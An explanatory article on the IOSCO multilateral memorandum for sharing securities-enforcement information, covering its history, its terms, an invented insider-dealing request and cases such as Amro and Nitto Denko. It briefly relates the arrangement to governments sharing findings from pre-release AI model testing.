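# The IOSCO memorandum on sharing enforcement information, and what it offers governments that test unreleased AI models

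## What is the IOSCO memorandum, and why did regulators want it?

The Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation and the Exchange of Information (MMoU) is a non-binding agreement under which securities regulators collect and share confidential information for one another's investigations. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide body of such regulators, adopted it in May 2002 and revised it in May 2012. Before signing, a regulator must show a panel of its peers that its national law lets it do what the agreement describes.

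Securities are tradable financial claims, mainly shares and bonds. Most countries where they are traded have a regulator that licenses brokers, checks what companies tell investors, oversees the exchanges and pursues fraud. In the United States this is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Much of the history below concerns the offence of insider trading, which means buying or selling securities based on important news that the public does not yet have, such as a coming takeover.

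IOSCO grew out of an inter-American group of regulators founded in 1974. It took its present form in 1983 and began to admit members from outside the Americas a year later. The legal scholar Janet Austin, in *The Power and Influence of IOSCO in Formulating and Enforcing Securities Regulations*, classes it as a network. Its members are agencies, not states, and it has no founding treaty or formal status in international law. It is a non-profit body based in Spain and funded by its members, who regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, according to FSC Belize's *FSC of Belize Becomes an Ordinary Member of IOSCO* (2026). IOSCO itself cannot legislate, but it can write standards and decide who can be a member.

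### Where a regulator's powers stop

On 15 March 2004 General Electric and InVision Technologies announced that General Electric would buy InVision for about $900 million. In the days before, somebody had bought call options on InVision, which gain value when the share price rises. The SEC did not know who had bought them, so it sued "One or More Unknown Purchasers", and a New York court kept about $2.7 million in the purchasers' accounts frozen. SEC staff (2004) describe the case in a training outline and add that the agency worked on it with an American options exchange and the British and Italian regulators.

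To identify the person behind such a trade, an investigator has to trace records from the broker who took the order to the account that paid for it, and then to the owner of the company that holds the account. Any of these may be abroad. The SEC can compel documents from a bank or telephone company at home, and its staff say it can use the same powers for a foreign regulator that asks. It has no such power of its own over a bank in another country. In another case from the outline, an insider at the software company AremisSoft secretly sold hundreds of millions of dollars of its stock, and about $180 million of the proceeds went into Isle of Man accounts in the names of two trusts. In fiscal year 2003, the SEC sent 309 requests for help to foreign regulators and answered 344 from them.

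### Treaty or memorandum

A treaty is the traditional way for governments to agree to share enforcement information. It binds the states that join it, but it requires long negotiations and domestic ratification, and Austin notes that the effort may end with nothing resolved. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what its parties intend to do. Agencies can conclude one themselves, and it creates no legal duty. IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) states that its provisions are "not intended to create legally binding obligations or supersede domestic laws".

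A memorandum cannot give a regulator a power that its legislature has withheld, or override a law that forbids banks to disclose information. The SEC's staff therefore consider the legal authority of the regulators on both sides the most important factor in whether they can cooperate at all, formally or informally.

The United States and Switzerland tried both instruments on the same problem within a few years. Insiders were trading on American markets through Swiss banks, and Honegger's *Demystification of the Swiss Banking Secrecy* recounts how bank secrecy repeatedly obstructed the SEC's investigations. The two countries had a treaty on mutual help in criminal matters, which dated from 1977 and had taken five years to make. It applied only to conduct that was a crime in both countries, a condition known as dual criminality, and Switzerland, like most countries then, did not prohibit insider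 trading. In 1982 the Department of Justice asked for information on the SEC's behalf in an insider-trading case known as Santa Fe, and the Swiss Supreme Court eventually refused. The SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?* reports that the SEC got the information through other channels, but the episode persuaded the Swiss government, the Swiss banks and the SEC that the treaty did not work for most securities violations. The American ambassador urged the SEC to find a way of dealing with foreign governments other than freezing assets and assigning blame.

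The United States and Switzerland signed a memorandum on 31 August 1982 that covered insider trading around takeovers and set out a procedure for the SEC's requests. The Swiss Bankers Association agreed separately that banks would have their clients waive confidentiality, so that a bank could answer a proper request without breaking the secrecy law. Edward Greene, the SEC's general counsel and one of the negotiators, told the SEC Historical Society that the arrangement kept bank secrecy in place and "predicated cooperation upon consent". In return, the SEC promised to try the memorandum and the two countries' existing treaty before asking an American court to order disclosure. Some critics called the memorandum an end-run around international law because it dropped the traditional requirement of dual criminality, under which the conduct must be a crime in both countries.

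The Swiss case supports the claim that two governments whose laws differ can agree on a procedure fairly quickly if neither has to bind itself, provided that somebody also deals with the law standing in the way. The memorandum did not bind the Swiss courts, and it relied on a private promise by the banks to supply what Swiss law did not. The case does not show that memoranda work better than treaties in general, because the treaty failed on one clause and might have worked without it.

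### Pair by pair

The SEC kept negotiating memoranda with individual countries. Its list of arrangements includes Japan and the United Kingdom in 1986, the Netherlands in 1989, Mexico in 1990 and Norway in 1991, and the total had passed thirty by 2004. Each text was adapted to the foreign market and its regulator's powers, and the two sides learned a good deal about each other while negotiating. Where no memorandum existed, the SEC relied on informal contacts (with Austria and Guernsey, for instance) or sent a request to foreign prosecutors under a legal assistance treaty, which meant going through the Department of Justice.

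Looking back on the twentieth anniversary of the MMoU, IOSCO (2022) called the result a complicated network of bilateral memoranda that was cumbersome to use. IOSCO was praising its own product there, but simple arithmetic bears it out. Among *n* regulators each can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting that way counts every pair twice, so the number of agreements needed to link them all is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

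If every pair of regulators signs its own agreement, ten regulators need 45 agreements and a hundred need 4,950 (100 × 99 / 2). A new regulator must then negotiate another hundred. If they all sign a single common text, a hundred regulators need a hundred signatures, and a newcomer adds just one. To change the terms later, they amend one document instead of several thousand.

The 4,950 figure is an upper limit, because many pairs of regulators would never have a case in common and a large regulator can cover most of its needs with a few dozen partners. But a careful fraudster would look for the pairs without an agreement, and the SEC's staff observed that offshore centres with poor records of cooperation tended to attract both violators and their money. A single case may also require several partners at once. Six foreign regulators helped the Australian regulator pursue Oswyn de Silva, a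 former Macquarie Bank fund manager who had traded offshore on inside information. According to the regulator's account in Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU Ten Years of Enhancing Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation*, restraining orders and a conviction followed in under seven months. Under the older system, Australia might have needed six agreements, already in force and broad enough to cover the case.

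A common text gives a legislature one published standard to meet, where before it might have faced a slightly different request from every partner. It does not reduce the number of national laws that have to change, because a hundred regulators work under at least a hundred sets of rules on secrecy and investigation, whichever kind of agreement they sign.

Bilateral memoranda remained in use after 2002, and IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the MMoU state that it replaces none of them. The Hong Kong regulator's table of partners, SFC's *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information*, lists the MMoU as the only arrangement with Albania, Algeria or Andorra, but shows a memorandum with Australia dating from September 1993. One of Dubai's regulators had more than 120 cooperation arrangements at the end of 2025, according to WAM's *DFSA, COSUMAF sign MoU, expanding capital market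 ties with Africa* (2026). Many such arrangements also cover day-to-day supervision, which falls outside the MMoU's purpose of enforcing and securing compliance with securities law.

### What IOSCO's members had already agreed

By 2001, IOSCO's members had been promising to help each other for fifteen years. In the very brief Rio Declaration of 1986, they called on one another to provide assistance "to the extent permitted by law" and on a reciprocal basis. More resolutions followed in 1989 and 1994. In 1991, IOSCO also adopted principles for the memoranda that its members were negotiating in pairs. Under these principles, a regulator should help even if the conduct would be legal in its own country, use its full domestic powers to do so, and keep the information exchanged confidential. The regulator that receives the information should be able to use it in enforcement proceedings.

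A more basic obstacle was that members differed widely in what information they could collect. A regulator could not tell another who was behind an account if brokers had never been required to record the name. A 1997 IOSCO resolution therefore addressed record keeping and the powers needed to obtain records. In 1998, IOSCO's full membership incorporated the resolution into the core principles it recommends for every country's securities law.

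IOSCO says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the provisions of the MMoU "are not new creations" and that it compiled them from these earlier texts. That is true of the wording, but it somewhat understates the memorandum's effect. The Rio formula promised help only as far as domestic law allowed, so a regulator whose law forbade almost all disclosure could keep its promise and send nothing. Signatories of the MMoU represent that no secrecy or blocking law should prevent them from collecting the listed information or handing it over, and IOSCO checks an applicant's legal authority before letting it sign. Austin sees a second purpose in this requirement, which is to press countries to change their laws.

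### From 11 September to Istanbul

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised concern that terrorists might have used financial markets to fund themselves. On 12 October IOSCO announced a Special Project Team to explore how securities regulators should respond, and this team wrote the MMoU. Austin says the attacks marked an important shift in approach, above all for the United States, which until then had preferred to negotiate its own memoranda one at a time.

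IOSCO's members met in Istanbul from 18 to 24 May 2002. Their Presidents' Committee, made up of the heads of the ordinary and associate members, endorsed the memorandum and encouraged members to take the steps needed to sign it. In the resolution endorsing it, IOSCO (2002) gave two reasons, the growth of international activity in securities markets and the events of 11 September, which also appear in the memorandum's preamble. IOSCO's *Final Communiqué Of The XXVIIth Annual Conference* (2002) claimed that the organisation was the first international body with a broad arrangement for combating securities violations around the world.

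The attacks explain the timing of the MMoU well, but its content much less. The Swiss treaty took five years, while the MMoU was endorsed about seven months after the team was created, and it is hard to imagine such speed without the attacks. The MMoU covers laws on fraud and manipulation, the sale of securities, market intermediaries and exchanges, but not terrorist financing. Regulators had wanted this information for ordinary fraud cases since at least the early 1980s, and the team could work fast because most of the clauses already existed.

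After the memorandum was endorsed, each regulator still had to apply to become a signatory. The Ontario Securities Commission's application succeeded on 16 October 2002, according to a notice published with its copy of the memorandum, and the SEC joined that same autumn. There were eight signatories in the first year and 26 by the autumn of 2004. IOSCO had 177 members in May 2002, but that total included stock exchanges and other bodies that could not sign.

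IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026), published in February, puts the number of signatories at 131. In May, IOSCO's monitoring group welcomed the latest signatory, the Financial Services Commission of Belize, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). The commission says it has been a signatory since December 2025, so the 131 probably include it.

Governments that test artificial intelligence may come to want a similar rule. AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office. Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. If an institute with that access finds something dangerous, other governments whose citizens will soon use the model would want to know, and perhaps to test the model themselves. But the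 shared material may contain trade secrets, or details that would help somebody misuse the model, and a developer that doesn't know where it will end up has a reason to refuse access. With a rule settled in advance, the first government would know what it may pass on, and the developer would know what the second may do with it.

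## What does a signatory promise, and how does a request run?

The body of the MMoU is eight pages long in IOSCO's 2012 version. Paragraphs 6 to 9 set out most of what a signatory promises to do for the others, and paragraphs 12 and 13 cover consultation and unsolicited information.

### A promise without legal force

Under paragraph 6(a), the memorandum only records the signatories' intentions, so a regulator cannot go to court if its request goes unanswered. The signatories' central promise, in paragraph 7(a), is to give each other "the fullest assistance permissible". Taken alone, the word "permissible" would make this promise no stronger than the one in the Rio Declaration.

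The representation about secrecy and blocking laws in paragraph 6(b) goes further than a promise to help, which nobody can test until a request arrives. A foreign lawyer can check a claim about a banking statute today by reading the statute. Under paragraph 12(a), the signatories consult when new legislation affects how the memorandum works, or when one of them has shown a change in its willingness or ability to meet the terms.

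Paragraph 6(c) leaves open every other way of getting information. The SEC promised Switzerland that it would try the agreed channels before going to an American court, but the MMoU contains no similar promise. A signatory can ask a fellow regulator for bank records and also seek them through prosecutors under a treaty or by having a court at home write to a court abroad (a "letter rogatory"). The SEC's *International Enforcement Assistance* mentions treaty requests and letters rogatory among the mechanisms the agency uses.

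### What one regulator can ask of another

The easiest requests are for information already in the requested authority's files, because the authority doesn't have to compel anyone to provide it. Its law must still allow it to share the information. The SEC, for example, may open its non-public files to a foreign authority that shows a need for them and gives assurances of confidentiality.

Most investigations need records that are still with a broker, a bank or a company. Paragraph 7(b)(ii) names the ones that a signatory should be able to obtain on request:

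- records made at the time of the trades and sufficient to reconstruct them, including the money and assets that moved into and out of bank and brokerage accounts in connection with them;
- for each trade, the account holder, the amount, time and price, and the person and firm that handled it, together with the beneficial owner and controller;
- information on who beneficially owns or controls companies and other entities set up in the requested authority's country.

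A beneficial owner is the person who benefits from an asset, whoever is named on the register. The records must exist, and IOSCO considers five years the normal period for keeping them. A regulator need not have every power itself. If only another public body in its country can demand bank records, for example, the regulator may go through that body. The body's terms for assistance and confidentiality must then match the MMoU's, and IOSCO usually expects a written commitment from it.

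A requesting authority can also ask for a statement from anybody who was involved in the conduct, even indirectly, or who has useful information. The text is looser here, because it refers to "taking or compelling" a statement, and IOSCO's guidance requires only the power to take one from a person who agrees to give it. Some signatories may therefore be unable to compel a statement, and a suspect in those countries can block the request by refusing.

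The list in paragraph 7(b) is a minimum, and signatories may do more. The requested authority carries out the request under its own procedures and with people it chooses. The requesting authority's staff do not investigate abroad, though paragraph 9(d) lets them attend an interview and supply questions where local law permits.

### When a regulator may refuse

Under paragraph 7(c), a signatory may not refuse a request because the type of conduct under investigation would be legal under its own law, the objection that defeated the American request in the Santa Fe case. A signatory can also help without having an interest of its own in the matter, and IOSCO checks for this when a regulator applies to sign.

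A regulator can give such help only if its national law allows it. The American statute lets the SEC gather evidence for a foreign authority "without regard to whether the facts stated in the request" would break American law. But the SEC must consider whether the foreign authority has agreed to help it in return, and whether helping would harm the public interest of the United States.

British law fits less neatly. Section 169 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* governs help from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates securities markets in the United Kingdom. The FCA may weigh four things when a foreign regulator asks it to investigate:

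- whether that regulator's country would give corresponding help;
- whether the case concerns a law with no close parallel in the United Kingdom, or a claim to jurisdiction that the United Kingdom does not recognise;
- how serious the case is, and how much it matters to people in the United Kingdom;
- whether helping is otherwise in the public interest.

If the FCA refused a request merely because British law had no close parallel, it would probably be acting lawfully but breaking its commitment under paragraph 7(c). The Act and the MMoU are compatible because the Act permits the FCA to consider the lack of a parallel but doesn't require it to, and by signing the MMoU the FCA has indicated that it won't refuse on that basis.

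Paragraph 6(e) gives four grounds on which a signatory may refuse:

1. The request would require it to violate its domestic law.
2. Its country has already begun criminal proceedings on the same facts against the same persons, or has already imposed final punishment on them for the same charges. The requesting authority can overcome this ground by showing that the sanctions it seeks would be of a different kind and would not duplicate the earlier ones.
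3. The request does not follow the MMoU's provisions.
4. Refusal serves the public interest or an essential national interest.

A signatory that uses the first ground to plead bank secrecy against a request for the listed records contradicts its own representation in paragraph 6(b). The ground can still properly cover information outside the list, or a method that local law forbids, such as questioning a witness under oath where the regulator has no power to do so. The requesting authority can usually cure a defect under the third ground by sending a corrected request. The fourth ground is by far the widest, because the MMoU defines neither "public interest" nor "essential national interest" and the regulator that wants to refuse is the first to decide what they mean.

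A regulator that refuses a request, or whose law makes the help unavailable, must give its reasons and consult the requesting authority. Paragraph 12(b) also calls for consultation when a request looks expensive to carry out. The two regulators read the MMoU's terms according to the requesting authority's law, unless that would push the requested authority beyond its legal powers. When an American regulator sends a request to a British one, "insider dealing" therefore has its American meaning, even if the British definition is narrower or wider.

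### An invented insider-dealing case

Suppose that Brannock Medical, a fictional company whose shares trade in New York, announces on 12 March that a larger rival will buy it for $29 a share. Between 3 and 9 March, somebody bought 60,000 Brannock shares at about $20 each, and so stands to gain roughly $540,000. The SEC uses American records to trace the orders to a London broker, Pellam Securities, but the records don't identify the client because Pellam placed the orders in its own name. The SEC needs the client's name to compare with its list of people who knew about the takeover in advance.

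So far the case has involved only American law and the SEC's own powers. SEC staff now draft a request based on Appendix C, the MMoU's standard form, and send it to the contact office that the FCA has named to IOSCO. In an emergency they could telephone first and follow up with a signed original.

| Item on the form | What the SEC writes |
|---|---|
| Facts and chronology | Dates of the purchases and of the announcement; the shares trade in New York; Pellam is a British firm that the SEC does not regulate |
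| Suspected breach | Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, an anti-fraud provision, with an explanation of how the purchases may have violated it |
| Help wanted | Account-opening papers, order records, payments in and out, the identity of the owner, and an interview with whoever gave the orders |
| How it will help | The SEC will compare the names with its list of people who knew of the takeover |
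| Period | 1 January to 31 March |
| Identifying details | Time and size of each trade and Pellam's reference numbers |
| Special precautions | Please do not alert the client until Pellam has produced the records |
| Interview | SEC staff would like to attend |
| Reply | Within thirty days, by encrypted transfer |

The form also has a space for any use of the information beyond those that the MMoU already permits. The SEC leaves it blank.

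In London, FCA staff check that the request is complete and falls within the MMoU. The memorandum gives them no power to act on it, so they must rely on British law. Section 169 of the Act lets the FCA either demand documents under section 165 or appoint an investigator. Staff consider the four statutory factors. The SEC would give the FCA the same help, insider dealing is also illegal in Britain, and the sum is substantial, even if nobody in the United Kingdom has lost money. They may also make their help conditional on the SEC contributing to the costs.

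An authority that receives a request may first try to help without using its formal powers. The FCA's *EG 3.7 Investigations to assist overseas authorities (section 169)*, part of a guide that the regulator replaced in 2025, had staff consider this option first. The FCA already holds Pellam's licensing papers and can send them at once if the SEC wants them, but its files don't contain the client's name. Pellam owes its clients confidentiality, so it would rather be ordered to disclose the name than asked for it.

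Section 165 applies only to "authorised persons", mainly firms licensed to do regulated investment business, as the English Court of Appeal explained in *Financial Services Authority (FSA) & Ors v Amro International SA & Ors* (2010). Pellam is such a firm, so the FCA orders it to produce the records. If Pellam objected, a British court would decide under British law. The records name the client as Tarnhow Ltd, an English company that an accountant in Leeds runs for its owner.

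The accountant has no such licence, so section 165 does not apply to him. So the FCA appoints an investigator, who can require anyone to hand over documents she reasonably considers relevant. The accountant's files show that Tarnhow belongs to the brother of a junior banker in New York. The banker worked on the takeover and is on the SEC's list.

The FCA conducts the interview under its *DEPP 7 Statement of policy on interviews*. It may let an SEC lawyer attend and ask questions once it is satisfied that the SEC will give the answers safeguards equivalent to British ones. The FCA's investigator stays in charge. She opens and closes the interview, decides on breaks, may inspect any document before the SEC lawyer asks about it, and can send him out of the room. She warns the brother that he has to answer every question, including the SEC lawyer's, and that the FCA will not use his compelled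 answers as evidence against him in a criminal or market-abuse case. He can bring a legal adviser, and the FCA will try to accommodate one who knows American law. He would be wise to bring one, because the FCA's assurance covers only its own use of the answers.

The FCA sends the documents and a copy of the recording to the SEC. American law then determines how the SEC can use them in court, within the limits on use and disclosure that the SEC accepted when it signed the MMoU.

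Suppose the investigator, while reading Tarnhow's statements, notices that Tarnhow also bought shares in a Toronto company just before a takeover there. Nobody in Canada has asked about this, but under paragraph 13 a signatory should make "all reasonable efforts" to pass on, without a request, whatever it considers likely to help another signatory enforce its laws. So the FCA should tell the Ontario regulator, as far as British law allows. This undertaking is hard to police, because a regulator that receives nothing cannot know whether another signatory had information to share.

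### Amro, Creon and their accountants

Nobody went to court in the invented case, though Tarnhow's owner might well have tried. Paragraph 6(d) would not have helped him, because it gives private persons no right under the MMoU to obtain, suppress or exclude information, or to challenge how a regulator carries out a request. But the MMoU leaves domestic law unchanged, so people keep whatever rights domestic law gives them. Some targets object in the country that sent the request. Forkast reported that the cryptocurrency company Ripple, which the SEC was suing, demanded that the agency stop asking foreign regulators about it. Others object in the country where the records are, and in 2009 a dispute over a London accountancy firm's files reached the courts in both countries.

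Amro International lent $2.5 million to an American company, Sedona Corporation, and could convert the debt into Sedona shares. The lower the share price on the conversion date, the more shares Amro would get. According to the SEC, Andreas Badian of Rhino Advisors, a firm that acted for Amro, drove the price down in 2001 by short selling (selling borrowed shares) on a huge scale. The SEC sued him and others in New York in 2006.

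By late July 2009 the SEC had about five weeks left to gather evidence. On Friday 24 July it emailed a request to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, under both the MMoU and a bilateral memorandum of 1991. It asked for papers going back at least to the start of 2000 that the accountants, Goodman Jones, held on Rhino, Amro, Creon Management (another Rhino client) and a list of related companies.

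The FSA telephoned the SEC on the Monday to ask whether it could narrow the request. FSA staff could not see why the period was so long, or why Creon and the related companies mattered, since the SEC's published complaint did not mention them. The SEC replied that it wanted to show a pattern of similar manipulation, which American rules of evidence accept as proof of intent, and it set out its reasons in writing the next day. Meanwhile, the FSA had asked the accountants, Goodman Jones, to hand over the papers voluntarily. They answered that they owed their clients confidentiality, and that it would be helpful if the FSA used its compulsory powers.

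FSA staff then considered the four factors that the FCA uses now. They cited the two memoranda, and the help the SEC had been giving under them, as evidence that the SEC would reciprocate. They identified a parallel British offence and recorded that the conduct was limited to the United States. They did not know whether it had affected anyone in the United Kingdom, but they saw a strong public interest in mutual assistance. The FSA appointed two investigators on 3 August, and the next day, eleven days after the SEC's email, the investigators ordered Goodman Jones to produce the documents. When the firm pointed out that "persons affiliated with" the companies was unclear, the investigators replaced the phrase with the names of Badian, his brother and his father.

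The defendants in New York asked the court there to make the SEC withdraw the request, and it refused twice. On 17 August, the day of the second refusal, Amro and Creon applied for judicial review in London. Mr Justice Collins largely agreed with them. He thought the FSA could not go beyond the allegations in the New York lawsuit, which concerned Sedona alone. He quashed the investigators' appointment and accepted the companies' undertaking to have the accountants hand over a much narrower set of papers.

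In February 2010 three appeal judges unanimously reversed Collins's decision. Lord Justice Stanley Burnton, who wrote the judgment, did not believe that Parliament had meant the FSA to "second-guess" another regulator about its own law or its need for the documents. The FSA was free to refuse, but it had asked pertinent questions, received sensible answers and considered the statutory factors. Collins had wrongly treated the matter like an exchange of documents in an English lawsuit. Because the FSA was helping with an investigation, its investigators needed only to reasonably consider the documents relevant, which the Court of Appeal called "a relatively low hurdle". Confidentiality did not raise that hurdle, because financial papers are normally confidential and the Act restricts what the FSA may do with them. The right to privacy required the order to be proportionate, but the court thought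 this requirement easy to satisfy in a case of suspected financial malpractice.

Amro and Creon also argued that the SEC's request did not meet the terms of either memorandum. The court held that this was immaterial, because only the Act sets the conditions for helping a foreign regulator. In England, a company therefore cannot defeat an investigation by finding faults in the request form. Nor would a flawless form have made the investigation lawful if the investigators had exceeded their powers under the Act. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, and this court deferred partly because the request came from the SEC, whose importance and reputation Stanley Burnton mentioned. A less well-known regulator might have had to explain its request more fully.

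Amro and Creon lost, but the ruling came almost six months after the SEC's August deadline. The court said that the SEC no longer needed the documents as urgently, possibly because of the litigation.

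## How is the information protected after it is handed over?

Once the FCA sends the Tarnhow papers and the interview recording to the SEC, it has no practical way to get them back. It has to rely on American law and on what the SEC promised when it signed the MMoU. Paragraph 10 limits what the SEC may use the material for, and paragraph 11 limits who else may see it.

### What the receiving regulator may use it for

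The SEC may use the material for the purposes it named in its request, which include enforcing the laws it cited there. Paragraph 10(a) also allows any purpose "within the general framework" of the stated one, and gives four examples:

- bringing a civil or administrative enforcement case;
- helping a self-regulatory organisation (a body such as a stock exchange that polices its own members) with surveillance or enforcement over the same trading;
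- helping with a criminal prosecution;
- investigating a general charge that applies to the suspected violation, if the charge concerns laws that the requesting authority administers.

Enforcement proceedings may be public, so the SEC can sue the banker and his brother and file Pellam's records as exhibits that any reporter can read. It can also pass the file to the Department of Justice, which it must do if it wants a criminal prosecution, because it can bring only civil cases. In their 2004 outline, SEC staff treat both uses as essential to any sharing arrangement, and they expect a foreign regulator to accept that its material may go to American prosecutors and self-regulatory organisations. A regulator that wants its documents to stay secret permanently should not send them under the MMoU.

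Paragraph 10(b) requires the requested authority's consent before the information is used for any other purpose. Suppose the SEC learns from Tarnhow's files that the banker took a share of earlier profits and never declared it. Tax is not securities law, so the SEC must get the FCA's consent before it tells the American tax authorities. It would also need consent to forward the papers to a regulator in a third country for that regulator's own investigation. If the SEC foresees such a use, it can ask for consent at the start, in the space on the request form.

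The phrase "general framework" leaves room for argument. If Tarnhow's account records also point to insider trading in another American company, the SEC might say that it is enforcing the same law against the same people, while the FCA might answer that it agreed to help only with Brannock. A careful regulator would ask the FCA before using the records in the second case. The rule for unsolicited information is also unclear. The list in paragraph 10(a) covers material sent "in response to a request for assistance", and Ontario made no request before the FCA told it about Tarnhow's Toronto shares. Ontario has to keep the tip confidential, but the two regulators have not agreed how Ontario may use it, so the FCA would be wise to state the permitted uses when it sends the tip.

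### What it must keep to itself

Under paragraph 11(a), both authorities keep the request, its contents and any consultations that follow confidential. A suspect who hears of a request may move money or destroy papers. The requested authority may reveal that a request exists only if it cannot carry out the request otherwise, and only after consulting the requesting authority. According to Forkast.News, the Monetary Authority of Singapore declined to confirm to a reporter whether the SEC had sought its help over Ripple, because such requests are confidential.

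Only the authorities make this promise, so a broker ordered to produce documents may warn its client unless local law forbids it. FXStreet (2021) reported that Ripple learned of the SEC's requests from one of the companies concerned. Litigation can also make a request public. In the Amro case, the English Court of Appeal described the SEC's request at length in a published judgment.

Under paragraph 11(b), the requesting authority may disclose the documents and information it receives only for the permissible uses or in response to a legally enforceable demand, such as a court order. Before complying with a demand, it must notify the requested authority and assert whatever exemptions or privileges the law offers. The requested authority then has time to object or explain its own law, but it cannot veto the disclosure. If those claims fail, the requesting authority can hand over the material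 without breaching the MMoU, which requires only "best efforts" to protect it.

Self-regulatory organisations need more care because many of them are businesses. A stock exchange that receives a foreign broker's client records could learn much about a competitor's customers. Before sharing anything with such a body, the requesting authority must make sure that the body can and will follow the same rules on confidentiality and use for as long as it holds the material, and that it will not use the information for competitive advantage. The MMoU has no matching clause for criminal prosecutors, although they may receive the same documents. Their country's criminal procedure determines what they disclose to a defendant or read out at a trial.

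Under paragraph 16(d), a signatory that leaves the MMoU, or that IOSCO removes, must go on treating the information it received as paragraph 11 requires. Senders would probably be uneasy without this rule, since an investigation file can stay sensitive for years. The promise is weakest after a signatory has left, because it then has much less to lose by breaking confidence than a current signatory, which risks losing the cooperation of the others. Only the former signatory's national law could compel it to keep the papers secret.

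### The American shield

National law matters while a regulator is still a signatory, too. The MMoU tells it to assert exemptions but cannot create any, which is why IOSCO asks each applicant how its law protects confidential material. (For personal data, some members added a separate arrangement in 2019.)

The U.S. Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal agencies' records, and section 24(a) of the Securities Exchange Act defines those records to include any document the SEC has obtained. Without an exemption, Pellam's client papers would be open to such a request from the day the SEC received them. The SEC recognised that this could make foreign regulators wary of sharing, and it asked Congress for protection. In November 1990, Congress added section 24(d), which is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

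Under section 24(d), nobody can compel the SEC to disclose a foreign securities regulator's records if two conditions hold, subject to the limits in section 24(g):

1. The foreign regulator has determined in good faith, and has told the SEC, that public disclosure would violate the laws that apply to it.
2. The SEC obtained the records under a memorandum of understanding or another procedure that it has authorised.

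The MMoU is such a memorandum, so the SEC already had this protection when it signed in 2002. Section 24(d) also satisfies the Freedom of Information Act's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) explains that the Act's Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold what another federal law protects, but only if that law meets certain tests, for instance by setting particular criteria for withholding. The last sentence of section 24(d) designates it as such a law.

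Because of the first condition, the American protection depends on the sender's own secrecy law. The FCA can make the required statement because British law restricts what it may disclose. A regulator whose law would let it publish the same papers could not honestly make that statement, and the SEC would have to look for a different exemption.

In 2010 Congress added section 24(f), which covers privileged material such as a lawyer's advice. Nobody can compel the SEC to disclose such material if the foreign regulator or prosecutor that sent it has told the SEC in good faith that it is privileged, even if only foreign law recognises the privilege. The SEC also keeps its own privilege over a document that it shares with a foreign regulator.

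Section 24(g) bars the SEC from using section 24 to withhold information from Congress, and leaves it free to obey a federal court's order in a case that the United States or the SEC has brought. Assuming that the FCA has made its statement about British law, the rules apply to the Tarnhow papers roughly as follows.

| Who wants the papers | Position under section 24 |
|---|---|
| A journalist, through a freedom-of-information request | The SEC may refuse |
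| Investors who are suing Tarnhow themselves | The SEC may refuse, because the exception for court orders does not extend to private lawsuits |
| The banker's brother, after the SEC sues him | A court can order the SEC to produce them |
| A defendant whom the Department of Justice prosecutes | A court can order the SEC to produce them |
| A congressional committee | The SEC cannot rely on section 24 to refuse |

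The exception for court orders protects defendants, who could otherwise face evidence from abroad without seeing the rest of the file. In the SEC's lawsuit against Ripple, for example, Ripple tried to stop the SEC's requests to foreign regulators and also asked to see them, along with the related correspondence. Forkast reported that the SEC offered the "substance" of the requests but not the correspondence, which it considered privileged or otherwise protected. Magistrate Judge Netburn (2021) denied Ripple's motion on 19 May.

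The SEC still had to give Ripple the documents it obtained through the requests, according to ForkLog. Forkast.News quotes Netburn warning that the court might bar the SEC from using as evidence any material from abroad that it had not disclosed beforehand. A foreign regulator that helps the SEC should therefore assume that a defendant may read its documents, even if the letters between the two regulators stay private.

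Section 24(d) has further gaps. It allows the SEC to refuse disclosure but doesn't require it to. The MMoU and section 24(b) restrict voluntary disclosure, with section 24(b) making it unlawful for SEC staff to release material against the agency's rules or use it for personal benefit. Section 24(d) also mentions only the SEC, so once a copy has gone to the Department of Justice, prosecutors would presumably need a separate exemption to refuse a freedom-of-information request for it.

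Congress can also change what the SEC may withhold. The notes in the U.S. Code show that in July 2010 it gave the SEC a broad right to withhold records obtained for surveillance and other oversight, then replaced that provision in October. Section 24(d), which protects foreign records, stayed the same through both changes except for its cross-references. PolicyRisk's *Public Availability of Information*, a copy of the section updated on 22 September 2026, shows that protection still in force with the same wording.

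### A different starting point in Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, section 378 of the Securities and Futures Ordinance imposes a duty of confidentiality on what the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) obtains in performing its functions, according to Clifford Chance's *Applicants win right to challenge SFC's provision of documents to Japanese regulators* (2016). Under section 186, the SFC may help a foreign regulator only if that regulator has similar functions and is subject to adequate secrecy provisions. The help must also serve the investing public, or assist the foreign regulator in its work without harming the public interest.

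American law sets a looser test for outgoing material, because section 24(c) lets the SEC decide which assurances of confidentiality are good enough. The SFC has to satisfy itself about the rules that bind the recipient, so a company that objects to a decision to share has more grounds to challenge it in court. A hedge-fund manager challenged one such decision in court after the SFC had helped Japan.

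### The Nitto Denko case

In September 2013 the Japanese company Nitto Denko announced that its shares would join the Nikkei index. Funds that follow an index have to buy a share when it joins, which can tempt traders to manipulate the price around that time. A Hong Kong firm, identified in the court papers only as AA, traded Nitto Denko shares for a Cayman Islands hedge fund it managed. In April 2014 another licensed firm reported the trading to the SFC as suspicious.

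Clifford Chance's *Hong Kong Court Clarifies Individuals' Right Against Self-Incrimination Under Section 181* (2019) reports that the SFC demanded AA's trading data in May 2014. In June it told the Japanese regulators about the suspicious report, and they asked for its help under the MMoU. In September and October it sent them AA's documents and written answers. On 27 and 28 November it interviewed AA's majority shareholder, known as EA, with Japanese officials present, and EA claimed the privilege against self-incrimination.

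On 5 December the Japanese securities watchdog announced that it was seeking a penalty of about ¥431 million against AA for market manipulation, a figure that later rose to ¥684 million. AA's solicitors complained to the SFC in January 2015 that news of the investigation had reached the media before the announcement and damaged the firm's business. In March the SFC sent Japan the recording of EA's interview.

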